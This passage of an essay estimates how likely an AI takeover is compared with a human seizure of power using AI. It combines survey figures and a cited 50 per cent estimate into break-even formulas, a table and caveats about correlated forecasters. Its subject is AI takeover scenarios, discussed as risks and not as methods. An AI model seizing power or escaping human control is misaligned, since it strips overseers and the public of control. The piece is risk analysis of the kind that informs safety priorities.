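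Polls of the general public are even less helpful. The Forecasting Research Institute asks the public, experts and practised forecasters about AI, and checks their accuracy over time. In late spring 2026 it asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. Insider.gr summarises the best answer to whether AI will kill everyone as "nobody knows", and the second best as "probably not", with odds that are still worryingly high. But a question about deaths can't separate the danger of people using AI from the danger of AI acting on its own. A dictator's war fought with AI might count, but a bloodless takeover by a dictator or an AI would not. Public opinion is probably better evidence of which precautions voters would support than of which kind of takeover is more likely.

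### Comparing the two probabilities

No survey gives a clean answer, but it is possible to combine the separate estimates roughly. Let $p$ be the probability of an AI takeover, and suppose that the 23 per cent applies to all the worlds in which no AI takes over. The probability of a human takeover is then

$$0.23(1-p).$$

The two are equally likely when

$$p = 0.23(1-p), \quad \text{so} \quad p = \frac{0.23}{1.23} \approx 19\%.$$

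Human takeover is more likely below that, and AI takeover is more likely above it. The table also shows how bad a human takeover would have to be, compared with an AI takeover, for their expected harm to be equal.

| AI takeover | Human takeover | Severity of human takeover needed for equal expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 22.3% | About an eighth of AI takeover's |
| 10% | 20.7% | About half |
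| 19% | 19% | The same |
| 30% | 16.1% | 1.9 times |
| 50% | 11.5% | 4.3 times |
| 70% | 6.9% | 10 times |

Someone who accepts Christiano's 50 per cent estimate should regard AI takeover as the greater danger unless a human takeover would be more than four times as bad. It is hard to believe that a human takeover would be that much worse if the AI takeover would cause extinction, but easier if the AI might rule decently, as Davidson suggests. If the chance of AI takeover is 10 per cent, human takeover is about twice as likely, so it is the greater danger unless it would be less than half as bad as AI takeover.

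The mean and median answers to AI Impacts' survey fall at different points in this range. If $p$ is the mean of 18.3 per cent, the two dangers are almost exactly equally likely, but if it is the median of 10 per cent, human takeover is twice as likely.

The break-even point also depends on the estimated chance of a human takeover in the remaining worlds. If that chance is $h$, the break-even value of $p$ is $h/(1+h)$, which is 9 per cent when $h$ is 10 per cent and 29 per cent when $h$ is 40 per cent. Christiano's estimate of roughly even odds is well above this range, but many researchers' answers are inside it.

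The formula implies that safety research is somewhat less valuable than it first appears, which matters to people deciding what to work on. If the research cut the risk of AI takeover from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, the risk of human takeover would rise from 11.5 per cent to 20.7 per cent, even if no politician became more ambitious, because humans would be more likely to still have control to fight over. The research would still be well worth doing, since the chance of either takeover would fall from 61.5 per cent to 30.7 per cent.

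### Why the calculation is rough

The biggest problem is that the absence of an AI takeover doesn't mean developers have solved alignment. Superintelligence might never arrive. Or people might keep a badly aligned system under control, or notice the danger and stop building it. Let $a$ be the probability that superintelligence arrives with alignment solved and no AI takes over, and let $k$ be the chance of a human takeover in the other worlds without an AI takeover. The probability of a human takeover is then

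$$0.23a + k(1-p-a).$$

Suppose $p$ is 10 per cent and $a$ is 40 per cent. The other worlds then make up the remaining 50 per cent, and the 23 per cent figure was not meant to cover them. If $k$, the chance of human takeover in those worlds, is 5 per cent, the total probability of human takeover is 11.7 per cent, barely above the 10 per cent for AI takeover. If $k$ is 30 per cent, the total is 24.2 per cent. A low $k$ makes sense if most of those worlds never build very powerful AI, but $k$ could be higher if a plotter could take over with imperfectly aligned systems, or if a government that halts AI development for everyone else keeps some for itself.

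The two estimates also cover different periods. Christiano is talking mainly about the next few years, while the 23 per cent estimate is conditional only on superintelligence arriving at some point this century. A risk that lasts for decades can add up to more than one that lasts three years, even if it is smaller in any given year. But a takeover in the next three years, by an AI or a person, would prevent a later one unless the first ruler fell.

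The calculation also doesn't allow for both a human and an AI takeover. If a president seized power with AI that later removed him, the formula would count only the AI takeover, even though preventing his coup might have prevented both. It leaves out dictators who take over a single country, too. Under a broader definition that included them, human takeover would be more likely than the table suggests but less severe on average.

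Finally, few people make these estimates, and they know one another's work. The 23 per cent comes from a post in the newsletter of Forethought, where Hadshar and Davidson work. Hadshar also wrote the profile of power concentration for 80,000 Hours, which republished Christiano's lectures, part of a series that Hinton hosts. People who take a danger seriously are also more likely to spend weeks estimating it than people who dismiss it.

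Agreement within such a group is worth less than it seems. If $n$ forecasters make errors of similar size and each pair's errors have correlation $c$, their average is about as accurate as that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}$$

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.8, ten forecasters are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation here, but people who read the same essays and discuss the same scenarios will probably make some of the same mistakes.

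The two critics of environmental alarmism writing in Breakthrough Journal object to any seemingly precise probability of catastrophe. They want people to examine the pathways to disaster and the assumptions behind the mathematics, and they expect new risks to look more like old ones than forecasters admit. This is a good reason not to treat 23 or 50 per cent as measurements. But a government that has to divide its attention between stopping coups and controlling AI systems is judging how likely a coup is compared with a loss of control over AI, whether or not it writes down a number. Writing one down at least lets other people check which assumption the decision depends on.
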